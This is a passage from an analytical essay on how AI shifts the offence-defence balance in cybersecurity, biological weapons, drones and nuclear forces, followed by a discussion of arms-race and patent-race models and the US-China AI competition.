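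Counting effects can't show whether AI favours attack or defence, since one large effect may outweigh ten small ones. Lohn also calls his evaluations preliminary and uncertain. Asking which effects apply to a given defender is more useful. The NCSC does this when it forecasts an almost certain divide between systems that keep pace with AI and a large proportion that become more vulnerable. Murphy and Stone have a similar concern about organisations that patch late.

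The table below gives a judgement for four kinds of defender. The right-hand column is less certain because it depends on how defenders use the time they have.

| Defender | While only approved users have the best models | Once anyone can download similar ones |
|---|---|---|
| Large software and cloud companies | Defence gains, because they get the models early and can fix flaws for all their customers | Defence probably keeps most of its gain |
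| Large organisations with security teams | Roughly even, depending on how quickly they patch | Attackers gain, unless patching and detection have become much faster |
| Small organisations, and any that depend on old equipment | Attackers gain, using weaker models and recently published flaws | Attackers gain most |
| Targets of foreign intelligence services | Unclear, since both sides have skilled people and good models | Little change, since these attackers did not depend on public models |

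For the last group, people may matter more as the models become more alike. A commentary from RUSI, a defence think tank in London, argues that if both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will come from what humans can still add, such as rare skills or a spy inside the organisation. Money matters less to this group because a government that badly wants a particular secret would have paid for the attack anyway, as Slayton's figures on Stuxnet suggest.

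Small organisations can move to a better row of the table by handing their systems to a large provider that will patch them within hours, as many already have. The risk is that they then all depend on the same defences. Suppose 1,000 small firms each have a 10 per cent chance of a break-in every year, so that about 100 of them suffer one. If they all move to a provider with a 1 per cent chance, the expected number falls to 10 a year, but that is an average over 99 years with no break-in and one year in which all 1,000 firms lose their data at once.

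## Biological weapons, drones and nuclear forces

AI's effect on the offence-defence balance for diseases, drones and nuclear missiles depends heavily on factories, buildings and geography, because defenders have to build something physical and get it to the right place in time. A software company, by contrast, can copy a patch to millions of machines almost for free.

### Why disease favours the attacker

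Once a contagious pathogen has infected a few people, it spreads without further effort by the attacker, whereas defenders have to design and test a vaccine, then manufacture and deliver every dose. The attacker also chooses when and where to release the pathogen.

Aveggio, Patel and colleagues at RAND looked for lasting differences of this kind in *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025). According to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a post that summarises the study, four of the five they identified favour the attacker. This four-to-one count doesn't show how large each difference is. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite the study as suggesting that attack currently has the advantage and that AI may increase it, but they don't adopt this view themselves. Dario Amodei thinks biology favours attack, but in a passage quoted in *You don't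 understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, he says future technology could conceivably shift the balance towards defence.

Disease is a poor weapon for most purposes. It can't hold territory, and it may spread to the attacker's own population. This helps explain why nearly every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. These drawbacks would matter less to a small group that wanted to kill indiscriminately, but such groups have mostly lacked the skill, materials and equipment. Much of the debate about AI and biology is therefore about whether AI can supply the skill.

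### How much AI helps a novice

AI models do very well in written tests of biological knowledge. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. But laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge that people learn through practice, such as how to tell by eye whether cells are healthy. A written test can't show whether a beginner could do the work with a model's advice.

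*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial of how LLM assistance affects novices' performance in biology. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best AI models of the time, including o3, without the developers' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

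The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. Their five tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. They had no instructions and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. Assessors did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

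| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed it, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily have arisen by chance. The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells and finished about six days sooner, but the difference in success rates was statistically significant only among participants who attended regularly. When Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

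After the trial, they also combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. So AI may have slightly hindered the participants or more than doubled their chances, but a much larger average effect is unlikely.

Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 5.2 and 6.6 per cent results are therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

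In the records of participants' questions, the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and supplies. The novices may not have known enough to notice these errors, and this could explain why the models helped so little with the harder tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for this comparison.

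The researchers made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the tasks, and not asking anyone to join the steps together. But participants could not study at home or ask a person for help, which made it harder. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and today's are much more capable. It is the best public evidence on what novices could do with AI then, but it is a poor guide to what a talented and determined person could do now.

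### What developers have found

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra safeguards because of its possible use in chemical or biological weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that its model had reached the relevant threshold, and Anthropic could not rule out that further testing would show its model had reached it. The safeguards were precautions taken under uncertainty, so they do not contradict the trial, which did not rule out a considerable effect either.

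Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5 without safeguards as able to "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders find such judgements hard to check because developers withhold many details to avoid helping attackers.

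Researchers still disagree about whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or enables people with little knowledge to attempt attacks. A model that makes frequent mistakes may help experts more, because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. But novices far outnumber experts, so even a small increase in their abilities could add many potential attackers.

Scientists also use specialised AI tools trained on biological data to predict or design molecules. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools, of which only 3 per cent had any safeguards. General-purpose models can now operate some of these tools for people who could not use them directly.

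Governments could restrict the riskiest tools and data, but medical researchers need many of them. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a proposal for tiered access in which anyone could use most biological data, but only legitimate scientists could use the data most relevant to misuse. Someone would have to decide which scientists are legitimate, and researchers at small or foreign institutions might find it hard to prove that they are.

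### How to slow an outbreak

Companies that make DNA to order can check each request for dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. The value of this screening depends heavily on how many companies do it. If nine companies out of ten screen perfectly, an attacker who knows which one doesn't can order from that one. Getting the tenth company to screen is then worth more than any improvement at the other nine.

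AI can also help an attacker disguise a request. In a 2025 *Science* paper, Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign proteins of concern and found that screening software missed many of the redesigned versions. They worked with the software's makers on a fix, and the updated software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to still work. As with software flaws, the defenders benefited because the researchers told them first.

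If a pathogen gets out, early detection gives defenders more time. Suppose cases double every four days. If a network that tests sewage or hospital samples detects the outbreak 20 days earlier, after five fewer doublings, there are 32 times fewer cases to trace and isolate. AI could help pick out an unfamiliar genetic sequence among millions of ordinary ones.

Cleaner indoor air can slow an airborne outbreak even if nobody has identified the pathogen. Suppose each infected person infects three others, and better ventilation, filters and germ-killing light halve that to 1.5. Starting from a single case, the tenth round of infection would then produce about 58 new cases instead of 59,000. The outbreak would still grow, but defenders would have much longer to respond. However, fitting out a country's buildings takes years, and clean air does little against diseases that spread by touch, food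 or water.

A vaccine can end an outbreak, but developing and testing one takes months. In 2020 scientists designed covid vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but the first authorisation based on a large trial came about 11 months later. If design took five of those 330 days, using AI to do it instantly would save less than 2 per cent of the time. AI will help more if it speeds up testing and manufacture, or if it helps researchers prepare drugs and vaccines against whole families of viruses before an outbreak.

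Even a good set of defences may not be enough. RAND researchers have studied a "saturating" scenario, in which a pathogen strains every countermeasure because it replicates and persists in the environment. People could not wait indoors for it to die out.

Most of these measures also protect against natural diseases, so they can be worth buying even if nobody ever attacks. But Bengio and colleagues point out that individual organisations tend to invest too little in them, because most of the benefit goes to others. Governments can correct this by paying for the measures or requiring them in building codes and research contracts.

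### What it costs to stop a drone

In late 2023 the US Navy shot down drones that Houthi forces in Yemen had launched in the Red Sea. Politico's *A $2M missile vs. a $2,000 drone* (2023) put the cost of the Navy's missiles at up to $2.1 million each, about a thousand times the estimated price of a drone.

Firing one missile at one drone can still be worthwhile at that ratio. If a drone has an even chance of doing $10 million of damage to a ship, stopping it saves $5 million on average, more than twice the price of the missile. Many such exchanges are harder to sustain. An attacker could buy 1,000 drones for $2 million. Even if it never missed, the Navy would need $2.1 billion of missiles to stop them all, and it would probably run out before then.

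Defence was also expensive for Israel in April 2024, when Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at it. Israel and its allies stopped nearly all of them. A former financial adviser to the Israeli chief of staff told the news site Ynet that the night had cost Israel four to five billion shekels, more than $1 billion. Israel spent much of this on stopping ballistic missiles, which are harder to hit than drones and much more expensive to build.

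These ratios can change quickly, because defenders don't have to keep using expensive missiles. Ukraine has turned to interceptor drones, which cost a few thousand dollars and ram or blow up the attacking drone. If an interceptor costs $3,000 and succeeds a third of the time, the defender spends $9,000 for each drone it brings down. The Shahed drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities cost about $35,000 each, according to a 2025 estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. On these numbers, the defender spends about a quarter as much as the attacker.

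Russia has responded by sending cheap decoys along with the armed drones. If half the drones in a raid are decoys that cost $5,000 each, the average drone costs $20,000, and defenders who can't tell them apart still spend $9,000 on each. The defence still spends less than the attacker, but its advantage is much smaller. A model that could identify decoys from radar or camera images would restore some of that advantage.

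### Hiding and finding

Cost ratios apply only if the defender sees the drone coming. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, argue that the main contest in air warfare since the 1960s has been between hiding and finding. Weapons have become so accurate that an enemy can probably destroy whatever it can find, so each side tries to find the other's forces without exposing its own.

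Drones are difficult for air defenders because a radar has to send out signals to find them, and those signals reveal where the radar is. Trenches that protect soldiers from gunfire offer little cover from a guided weapon overhead. But defenders can detect and jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot.

Calcara and colleagues tested three common claims: that drones favour attack, help weak states against strong ones, and make close combat unnecessary. They studied wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory over which Armenia and Azerbaijan fought in 2020. Many commentators credited Azerbaijan's victory in that war to its Turkish drones.

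Azerbaijan had converted old crop-dusting planes to fly by remote control and used them as bait. When Armenian radars switched on to track the planes, Azerbaijani forces located and destroyed the radars. Drones then attacked Armenian tanks and troops, many of them in the open. Some of Armenia's older defence systems could detect the drones but not reach them, because they flew too high.

Later in the war, Armenian forces used newer air defences and Russian jamming equipment, which reduced the drones' advantage but came too late to change the result. The drones helped the side that was already stronger, since Azerbaijan spent more than three times as much on defence as Armenia in 2020. In the most important battle, for the city of Shusha, about 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers marched for five days over rough ground and fought at close range, while fog kept the drones from taking part.

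Calcara and colleagues conclude from these cases that drones do not by themselves shift the balance towards attack. Biddle makes a similar argument about tanks, and they adapted his theory to the air. They made the same argument about drones in *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (2022), five months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Their study covers only large drones, which weigh more than 600 kilograms at take-off and fly at medium altitude for many hours. An army has too few of these to lose many. Much of the later fighting in Ukraine has involved small drones that cost a few hundred dollars each. Armies buy these by the hundred thousand and expect to lose them, so each drone has less need to avoid detection if enough others follow it.

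### Massed drones at the front and behind it

Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calls the result a "mass effect" and argues that it challenges the traditional principle of concentrating one's forces. He draws on mathematical models of battle, including Lanchester's laws. In Lanchester's model of aimed fire, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. So 100 expensive units can match 1,000 cheap ones only if each expensive unit is 100 times as effective as a cheap one. If the two sides have the same budget, each expensive unit costs only ten times as much, and the cheap units will usually win.

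The law assumes that every unit can find and fire at every enemy, which is rarely true. It fits best where units have nowhere to hide. This helps explain why the same cheap drones can strengthen defence in one place and weaken it in another.

On land, attackers have to move, and drones make moving forces easy to find. An army that gathers tanks for a breakthrough gives the other side's drones a cluster of targets, while the defenders can stay in dugouts and under trees. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. They also found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. If each drone cost $500 and 70 per cent failed, Ukraine would spend about $1,700 per hit, so several hits would still cost far less than a tank worth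 millions.

Drones can also help an attacker on land, for example by cutting the roads that bring the defenders food and ammunition. But the front in Ukraine has moved slowly, which suggests that drones have so far helped the defence more.

Airfields, power stations and oil refineries can't be moved or hidden, and the attacker knows where they are. The attacker can also save up drones and send them all at once. Hughes's salvo equations, another of the models that Davis uses, show why this works. In a simple version, a site can stop 50 drones in one raid. A raid of 50 gets none through, but one of 60 gets 10 through and one of 100 gets 50 through. If the attacker can choose among ten such sites, the defender needs 500 interceptors to stop a raid of 50 at any of them, unless it can move interceptors between sites in time.

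On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front, with 117 drones hidden in lorries and launched from nearby. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit, of which perhaps 10 were destroyed. Even the lower figure is a large loss, since Russia no longer makes most of these bombers. The raid exploited surprise, so a second one would probably do less damage.

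AI could reduce the value of jamming, one of the main defences against small drones. If a drone can recognise its target and steer itself for the last kilometre, jamming its link to the pilot near the target no longer stops it. AI could also let one person direct many drones, which would help an army with more drones than trained pilots. Defenders can use the same technology to aim guns and interceptor drones automatically. On the land front, using AI in drones and in defences against them may both strengthen the defence. At fixed sites, the result depends on whether defenders can produce cheap interceptors as quickly as attackers can produce drones.

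### Why hiding matters more for nuclear forces

The contest between hiding and finding predates drones, and Calcara and colleagues took the idea partly from Owen Cote's history of the US Navy's hunt for Soviet submarines. Nuclear powers depend on some of their weapons staying hidden, because a rival that could destroy them all in a first attack would not have to fear retaliation.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after a first attack. States protect it by putting missiles in hardened underground silos, on mobile lorries or on submarines. Silos have become less safe as missiles have become more accurate. *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, estimated that a warhead from an American submarine had a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80 per cent chance in 2017. Lorries and submarines survive mainly because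 an attacker doesn't know where they are.

A mobile launcher is hard to hit because it keeps moving after the attacker has seen it. If it travels at 40 kilometres an hour and a weapon arrives an hour after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere within a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres. If the weapon arrives after 15 minutes, the circle shrinks to about 310 square kilometres. Satellites and drones already collect more images than people can examine, so AI that finds launchers in those images as they arrive could remove much of the delay.

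Submarines are harder to find, because radio waves and light don't travel far in seawater. Navies listen for them with underwater microphones, and AI might pick out a faint engine from the noise of waves, ships and whales, but only if the sound reaches a microphone. False alarms are also a serious problem. Suppose ten submarines are hiding in an ocean that the searcher divides into 100,000 squares. A system that finds nine of them but raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the empty squares produces nine correct detections and about 100 false alarms. If AI cut the false-alarm rate to 0.001 per cent, there would be only about one false alarm.

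### How many survivors are enough

An attacker needs to destroy nearly every launcher, since even one surviving missile could destroy a city. The table below assumes that the attacker has the same chance of destroying each launcher and that the outcomes are independent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 10 survives |
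|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 35% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 90% |

A country with 100 hidden launchers is safe against an attacker that can destroy 90 per cent of them, but one with ten launchers is not. Better detection therefore threatens small nuclear forces first. Assuming that launchers are found independently of one another may also overstate a force's safety. If all of a country's submarines share a design flaw that makes them audible, an attacker that finds one may find them all.

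States can also make hiding easier. They can build quieter submarines, keep them near home behind friendly ships, jam satellites, or put dummy launchers on the roads. With nine convincing decoys for every real launcher, an attacker faces ten times as many targets. AI may also help, for example by planning routes that avoid passing satellites or by making decoys give off realistic signals, in which case the attacker needs better AI to tell them from real launchers.

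The attacker's uncertainty also protects the defender. An attacker can test its sensors on its own submarines, but it can't rehearse destroying another country's entire nuclear force. A leader who ordered such a strike would risk losing cities to retaliation if the system, never used before, failed.

But the defender is also uncertain, because it can't rule out that its rival has secretly found its submarines. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn argue in RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that what rivals believe about AI may matter as much as what it can do. A government that fears a disarming attack may build more weapons, give local commanders authority to fire, or plan to launch as soon as it receives a warning. Each of these steps makes its retaliation more certain but also makes accidental war more likely.

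Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) set out research questions in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* after five workshops with experts. They note that AI can improve detection and crisis response but also enable more destabilising weapons, which complicates traditional ideas about the offence-defence balance and arms races. There is so little public evidence about the best sensors that claims that AI will soon make submarines easy to detect deserve caution, as do claims that it never will.

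### When a shield makes both sides less safe

Stronger defences usually make a rivalry safer, but missile defence can make it more dangerous, because a system too weak to stop a full attack may still stop retaliation weakened by a first strike.

Suppose country B has 200 nuclear missiles, and country A could destroy 90 per cent of them in a first strike. A then builds a shield that can stop 30 missiles.

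| Who strikes first | Missiles B can launch | Missiles that hit A without the shield | Missiles that hit A with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 200 | 200 | 170 |
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The shield protects A completely if A attacks first, but does little if B does. B will notice this even if A built the shield purely out of fear. In a crisis, B has more reason to fire before it loses its missiles, and A knows this.

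B can also restore its ability to retaliate by building more missiles. For 20 to get through the shield, 50 would have to survive A's first strike, so B would need 500 missiles instead of 200. A's 30 interceptors would then have led B to build 300 more missiles, leaving A worse off if B ever fires first. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted much of this reasoning when they limited missile defences in the ABM Treaty of 1972.

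Better missile detection makes the problem worse. If AI helped A find and destroy 99 per cent of B's 200 missiles, even a weak missile defence could probably stop the remaining two. B therefore has to consider A's sensors and missile defences together, although A may have bought them for separate reasons.

A shield around missile silos is less threatening than one around cities, because it protects the ability to retaliate rather than the ability to escape retaliation. A small shield could also stop an accidental launch or an attack by a state with few missiles. But a rival has to judge what a limited shield could become. After President Trump ordered work on a missile shield for the whole United States in January 2025, China and Russia called the project "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement that May. They have an interest in saying so, but the table suggests that their worry is reasonable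 if the shield works. Doubts about whether it would work offer limited reassurance, since B's planners are likely to assume that it will.

### Minutes to decide

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine may take half as long or less. In that time officers have to detect the launch, decide whether it is real, reach the head of government and carry out any order.

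AI could give leaders more time to think. If it cuts the time analysts need to judge an alarm from ten minutes to two, a leader gains eight minutes. But a rival may also use AI to attack faster, or the leader's own side may use up the extra minutes by planning a quicker response.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to start with so few. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles. Petrov used knowledge about how people plan wars, which a system trained only on satellite images would not have. Developers also cannot train a model on real nuclear missile attacks, because there have never been any.

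Even after a warning system improves greatly, most of its alarms can still be false. Suppose a real surprise attack happens once every 1,000 years and the system raises a false alarm once every ten years. Only about one alarm in 100 is then real. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, about one in 11 is real. An officer should still doubt the alarm, but may find that harder after decades without a mistake. Bengio and colleagues call this tendency to trust machines too much "automation bias", and it can make a human check much weaker than it looks.

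The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. How much control that gives a leader depends partly on whether the country's nuclear forces would survive an attack. A government can wait to see whether a missile warning is real if it is confident its submarines will survive, but it can't safely wait if it expects to lose its whole force within half an hour, even if a human makes the final decision.

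## What makes a competition a race

Governments have hurried to build missiles partly because they feared losing their nuclear forces to a first strike. Companies hurry to get a patent or win customers, and people call all of these contests races.

A competition is a race only if the reward depends on being ahead, so that a rival's speed can give a competitor a reason to hurry. Suppose only the first company to finish a product earns a prize of 10. One company can finish in two years, or in one year at an extra cost of 3. If its only rival needs three years, hurrying wastes 3, because the company would win anyway. If the rival will finish in 18 months, the company wins only by hurrying, which leaves it 7 better off. If the rival will finish in six months, hurrying again wastes 3, because the company would lose anyway. A faster rival therefore gives a competitor more reason to hurry only while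 the competitor can still win.

Many rivalries aren't races in this sense. If two countries use AI to process tax returns, the slower one still gets the full benefit when it catches up.

### Weapons, discoveries and markets

| Kind of race | What being ahead means | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Having stronger forces than a rival | At no fixed point, since either side can build more |
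| Race for a discovery | Finishing first | When somebody makes the discovery |
| Race for a market | Winning customers before they commit to a rival | When most customers have chosen, often with room for several sellers |

Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, describes arms races as enduring rivalries between hostile powers that lead them to compete in acquiring military capability. He repeats a historian's warning that the sporting metaphor can mislead because an arms race, unlike an athletics race, has no start or finish.

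Competition for a market becomes a race when early sales make later ones easier. For example, programmers write apps for the phone that most people own, which makes that phone more attractive to the next buyer. Coming second is worse in some races than in others. The runner-up for a patent may get nothing, but the second-largest phone maker can earn billions, and a country with the second-strongest army may still be able to defend itself.

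### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, served in an ambulance unit during the First World War and began trying to describe the causes of war mathematically. His best-known model has one equation for each of two countries, A and B:

dx/dt = *k*y − *a*x + *g*

dy/dt = *l*x − *b*y + *h*

- x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change.
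- *k*y is A's reaction to B's arms. If *k* is 1, A adds one unit a year for every unit B has. *l*x is B's reaction to A's arms.
- −*a*x is the restraint that comes from the expense and fatigue of keeping up A's own arms. −*b*y is the same for B.
- *g* and *h* are grievances, which make a country arm even if its rival has no weapons. They are negative if the country is content.

Suppose the two countries have the same restraint, *a*, and both start with no arms, with *k* = *l* = 1 and *g* = *h* = 10. Their arms then stay equal, so each equation becomes dx/dt = (1 − *a*)x + 10. Growth stops when dx/dt is zero, at x = 10/(*a* − 1).

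| Restraint (*a* = *b*) | Each side's arms after 5 years | After 20 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.25 | 29 | 39.7 | 40 |
| 1 | 50 | 200 | No limit |
| 0.75 | 100 | 5,900 | No limit |

Reducing restraint from 2 to 1.25 quadruples the final level of arms, and reducing it to 1 or less lets arms grow without limit. If the two countries have different coefficients, the build-up levels off only if the product of their restraint coefficients, *ab*, is greater than the product of their reaction coefficients, *kl*.

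Removing the grievances may not be enough to stop a race. Suppose restraint is 0.75 and both countries are content, with *g* = *h* = −10. If each starts with 39 units of arms, both gradually disarm, but if each starts with 41, both arm without limit, although neither wants anything from the other. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* quotes Richardson's view that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions "is really only defensiveness".

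Richardson also tried a version in which each country reacts to the difference between its rival's arms and its own. With restraint of 0.75 and grievances of 10, the two sides then settle at about 13 instead of arming without limit, because a country that has caught up has no further reason to react. This version always settles if there is any restraint. Since real arms races escalate without settling, he concluded that this kind of rivalry could not fully explain them.

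Richardson tested his original model on the years before the First World War. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted the yearly increase against the total, the points lay very close to a straight line, as his model predicted. The line implied that the race would start once spending passed about £195 million. But he had only four points, and Smith notes that budgets can also grow in this way for purely domestic reasons, or because both sides are responding to a third country.

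### What the equations omit

The countries in Richardson's model do not make choices. Richardson said the equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". A government that foresaw the spiral might propose a treaty, but the countries in the model react only to the arms that exist now. The model also does not include a decision to go to war, so a runaway build-up could just as well end in bankruptcy as in war.

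The constants include the domestic causes of arming but don't show them separately. An arms manufacturer may lobby for a new bomber, or a navy may want to keep its share of the budget, whatever a rival does. Some researchers who have traced the histories of individual weapons think such pressures explain arms races better than reactions to a rival do.

Adding a third country can also change the result. If each country has restraint of 1.25 and reacts to every rival with *k* = 1, any two of them settle at 40, but all three together never settle because each reacts to two rivals with no more restraint than before.

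Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, supposed that the motives in his equations were common to all nations, though the constants might differ. Smith reports that most surveys of later research find only limited evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan's military spending seemed to fit such equations from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both countries became nuclear powers. The model is therefore more useful for showing how a spiral can happen than for forecasting one.

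### Why a competitor that is behind may give up

In Richardson's model, a country arms faster when its rival has more weapons. Economists who study patent races have found that a company that is behind may drop out rather than speed up.

Suppose a patent is worth 100 and each company that pursues it to the end has to spend 60. A company that pursues it alone makes 40. If two equally matched companies pursue it, each has an even chance of winning, so each receives 50 on average and loses 10 after its spending. One of them should leave, but because they are equally matched, neither has more reason to leave than the other.

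Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), show that a company may have to leave a race even if it started only a day after its competitor. In their first model, a company's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience, and neither company can speed up its research. If both stay in, the leader is the first to reach the point where carrying on is worthwhile even against a competitor. The follower would then have to leave, having lost money until then. Since both companies can foresee this, the follower leaves at once, which is called pre-emption, and the leader may then face no competition.

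The result changes if the follower can leapfrog, or overtake the leader before the race ends. Fudenberg and colleagues' second model splits research into two stages, such as finding a promising idea and then turning it into a working design. A follower may get lucky and finish the first stage before the leader, which makes it the favourite. Both companies may therefore compete until one reaches the second stage, when the other may drop out. To stay in the race, a follower needs a chance of becoming the favourite, not just a chance of winning.

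Secrecy can also allow leapfrogging. If companies learn of each other's progress only after a delay, a follower can catch up before the leader responds. As the delay shrinks towards zero, the follower again gives up. *Preemption Games with Private Information* extends this kind of analysis to companies whose progress is secret and unpredictable, and finds that stronger patents don't necessarily make companies disclose more.

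In these models, races are fiercest between close competitors, and a large lead can end a race. It is risky to apply that conclusion to governments, because a company that gives up on a patent race can make something else, whereas a government that thinks its rival's lead threatens its survival can't simply drop out of the competition. It may instead turn to a different weapon, as weaker powers have often done.

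### The missile gap

Neither theory requires a competitor's beliefs about its rival to be true. For much of the period from 1957 to 1961, the United States feared a Soviet missile lead that did not exist.

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to another continent. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. The columnist Joseph Alsop wrote in 1959 that the Soviet Union would have 1,500 by 1963 and the United States 130. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears by boasting that missiles were coming off the production line "like sausages".

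In 1961, satellite photographs showed ten Soviet missiles ready for use, compared with 57 American ones. A later count put the Soviet number at four.

President Eisenhower had already seen photographs from U-2 spy planes that suggested the higher estimates were wrong. He didn't publish them, because the flights were secret and violated Soviet airspace. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap and won the presidency in 1960. Within weeks of taking office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, or that if there was one, it favoured the United States.

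The American build-up continued anyway, and by 1967 the country had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The false estimates alone can't easily explain this, since the government had known for six years that they were wrong. Domestic politics and the wish to stay ahead must have contributed too. The Soviet Union, which was in fact behind, built missiles quickly in the 1960s and overtook the United States in number around 1970.

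According to a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, later wrote that his colleagues had believed they were in "a desperate race" with a totalitarian opponent. The article calls the missile gap a mistaken sprint but accepts that some sprints are justified.

Governments also underestimate their rivals. Wohlstetter (1974), an American nuclear strategist, argued that the missile gap lasted about three years, while the United States underestimated future Soviet deployments of missiles and bombers for far longer. In 1949 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The missile gap therefore doesn't justify assuming that a feared rival is weak.

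### The Manhattan Project

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Leo Szilárd, a physicist who had fled the Nazis, had helped write it. Roosevelt approved serious funding in October 1941. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale bomb programme, and Germany's scientists continued only a small reactor research project. The Americans did not know this, and the Manhattan Project went on to cost about $2 billion.

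In November 1944 an American mission found papers in Strasbourg that convinced its chief scientist that Germany had no bomb and was not close to making one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Manhattan Project at the end of that year because its original purpose had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb on 16 July.

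*Are you really in a race?* treats both the Manhattan Project and the missile gap as sprints based on a mistake. The mistake about the bomb is clearer in hindsight than it could have been in 1941. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission in December 1938, and the harm if Hitler got a bomb first would have been enormous, so even a modest chance that he was trying to build one could justify the project.

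Fear of a German bomb was enough to start the Manhattan Project, but the decision to continue after 1944 is harder to defend as a response to Germany. By then officials wanted the bomb for the war against Japan, and some were thinking about the Soviet Union.

### Are the United States and China racing?

American models are slightly ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best Chinese models had lagged the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the late-2026 estimates range from six to nine months. In September 2026 President Trump put the American lead at about a year, according to the Brazilian report *'Meu foco é vencer a China'* (Exame, 2026).

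The difference in computing power is larger. Epoch estimated in 2025 that, among the AI supercomputers it sampled worldwide, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power and China about 15 per cent. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and that extra power can't replace the advanced chips and memory that Chinese companies lack.

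Qian also does not think that researchers returning to China will close the gap. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as the leading American ones, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

China's stated aims are broader than building the most capable model. A 2017 government plan aimed to make China a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2025 the government added targets for spreading AI through the economy, including 90 per cent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2030. These targets would be a poor fit for a country that cared only about being the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

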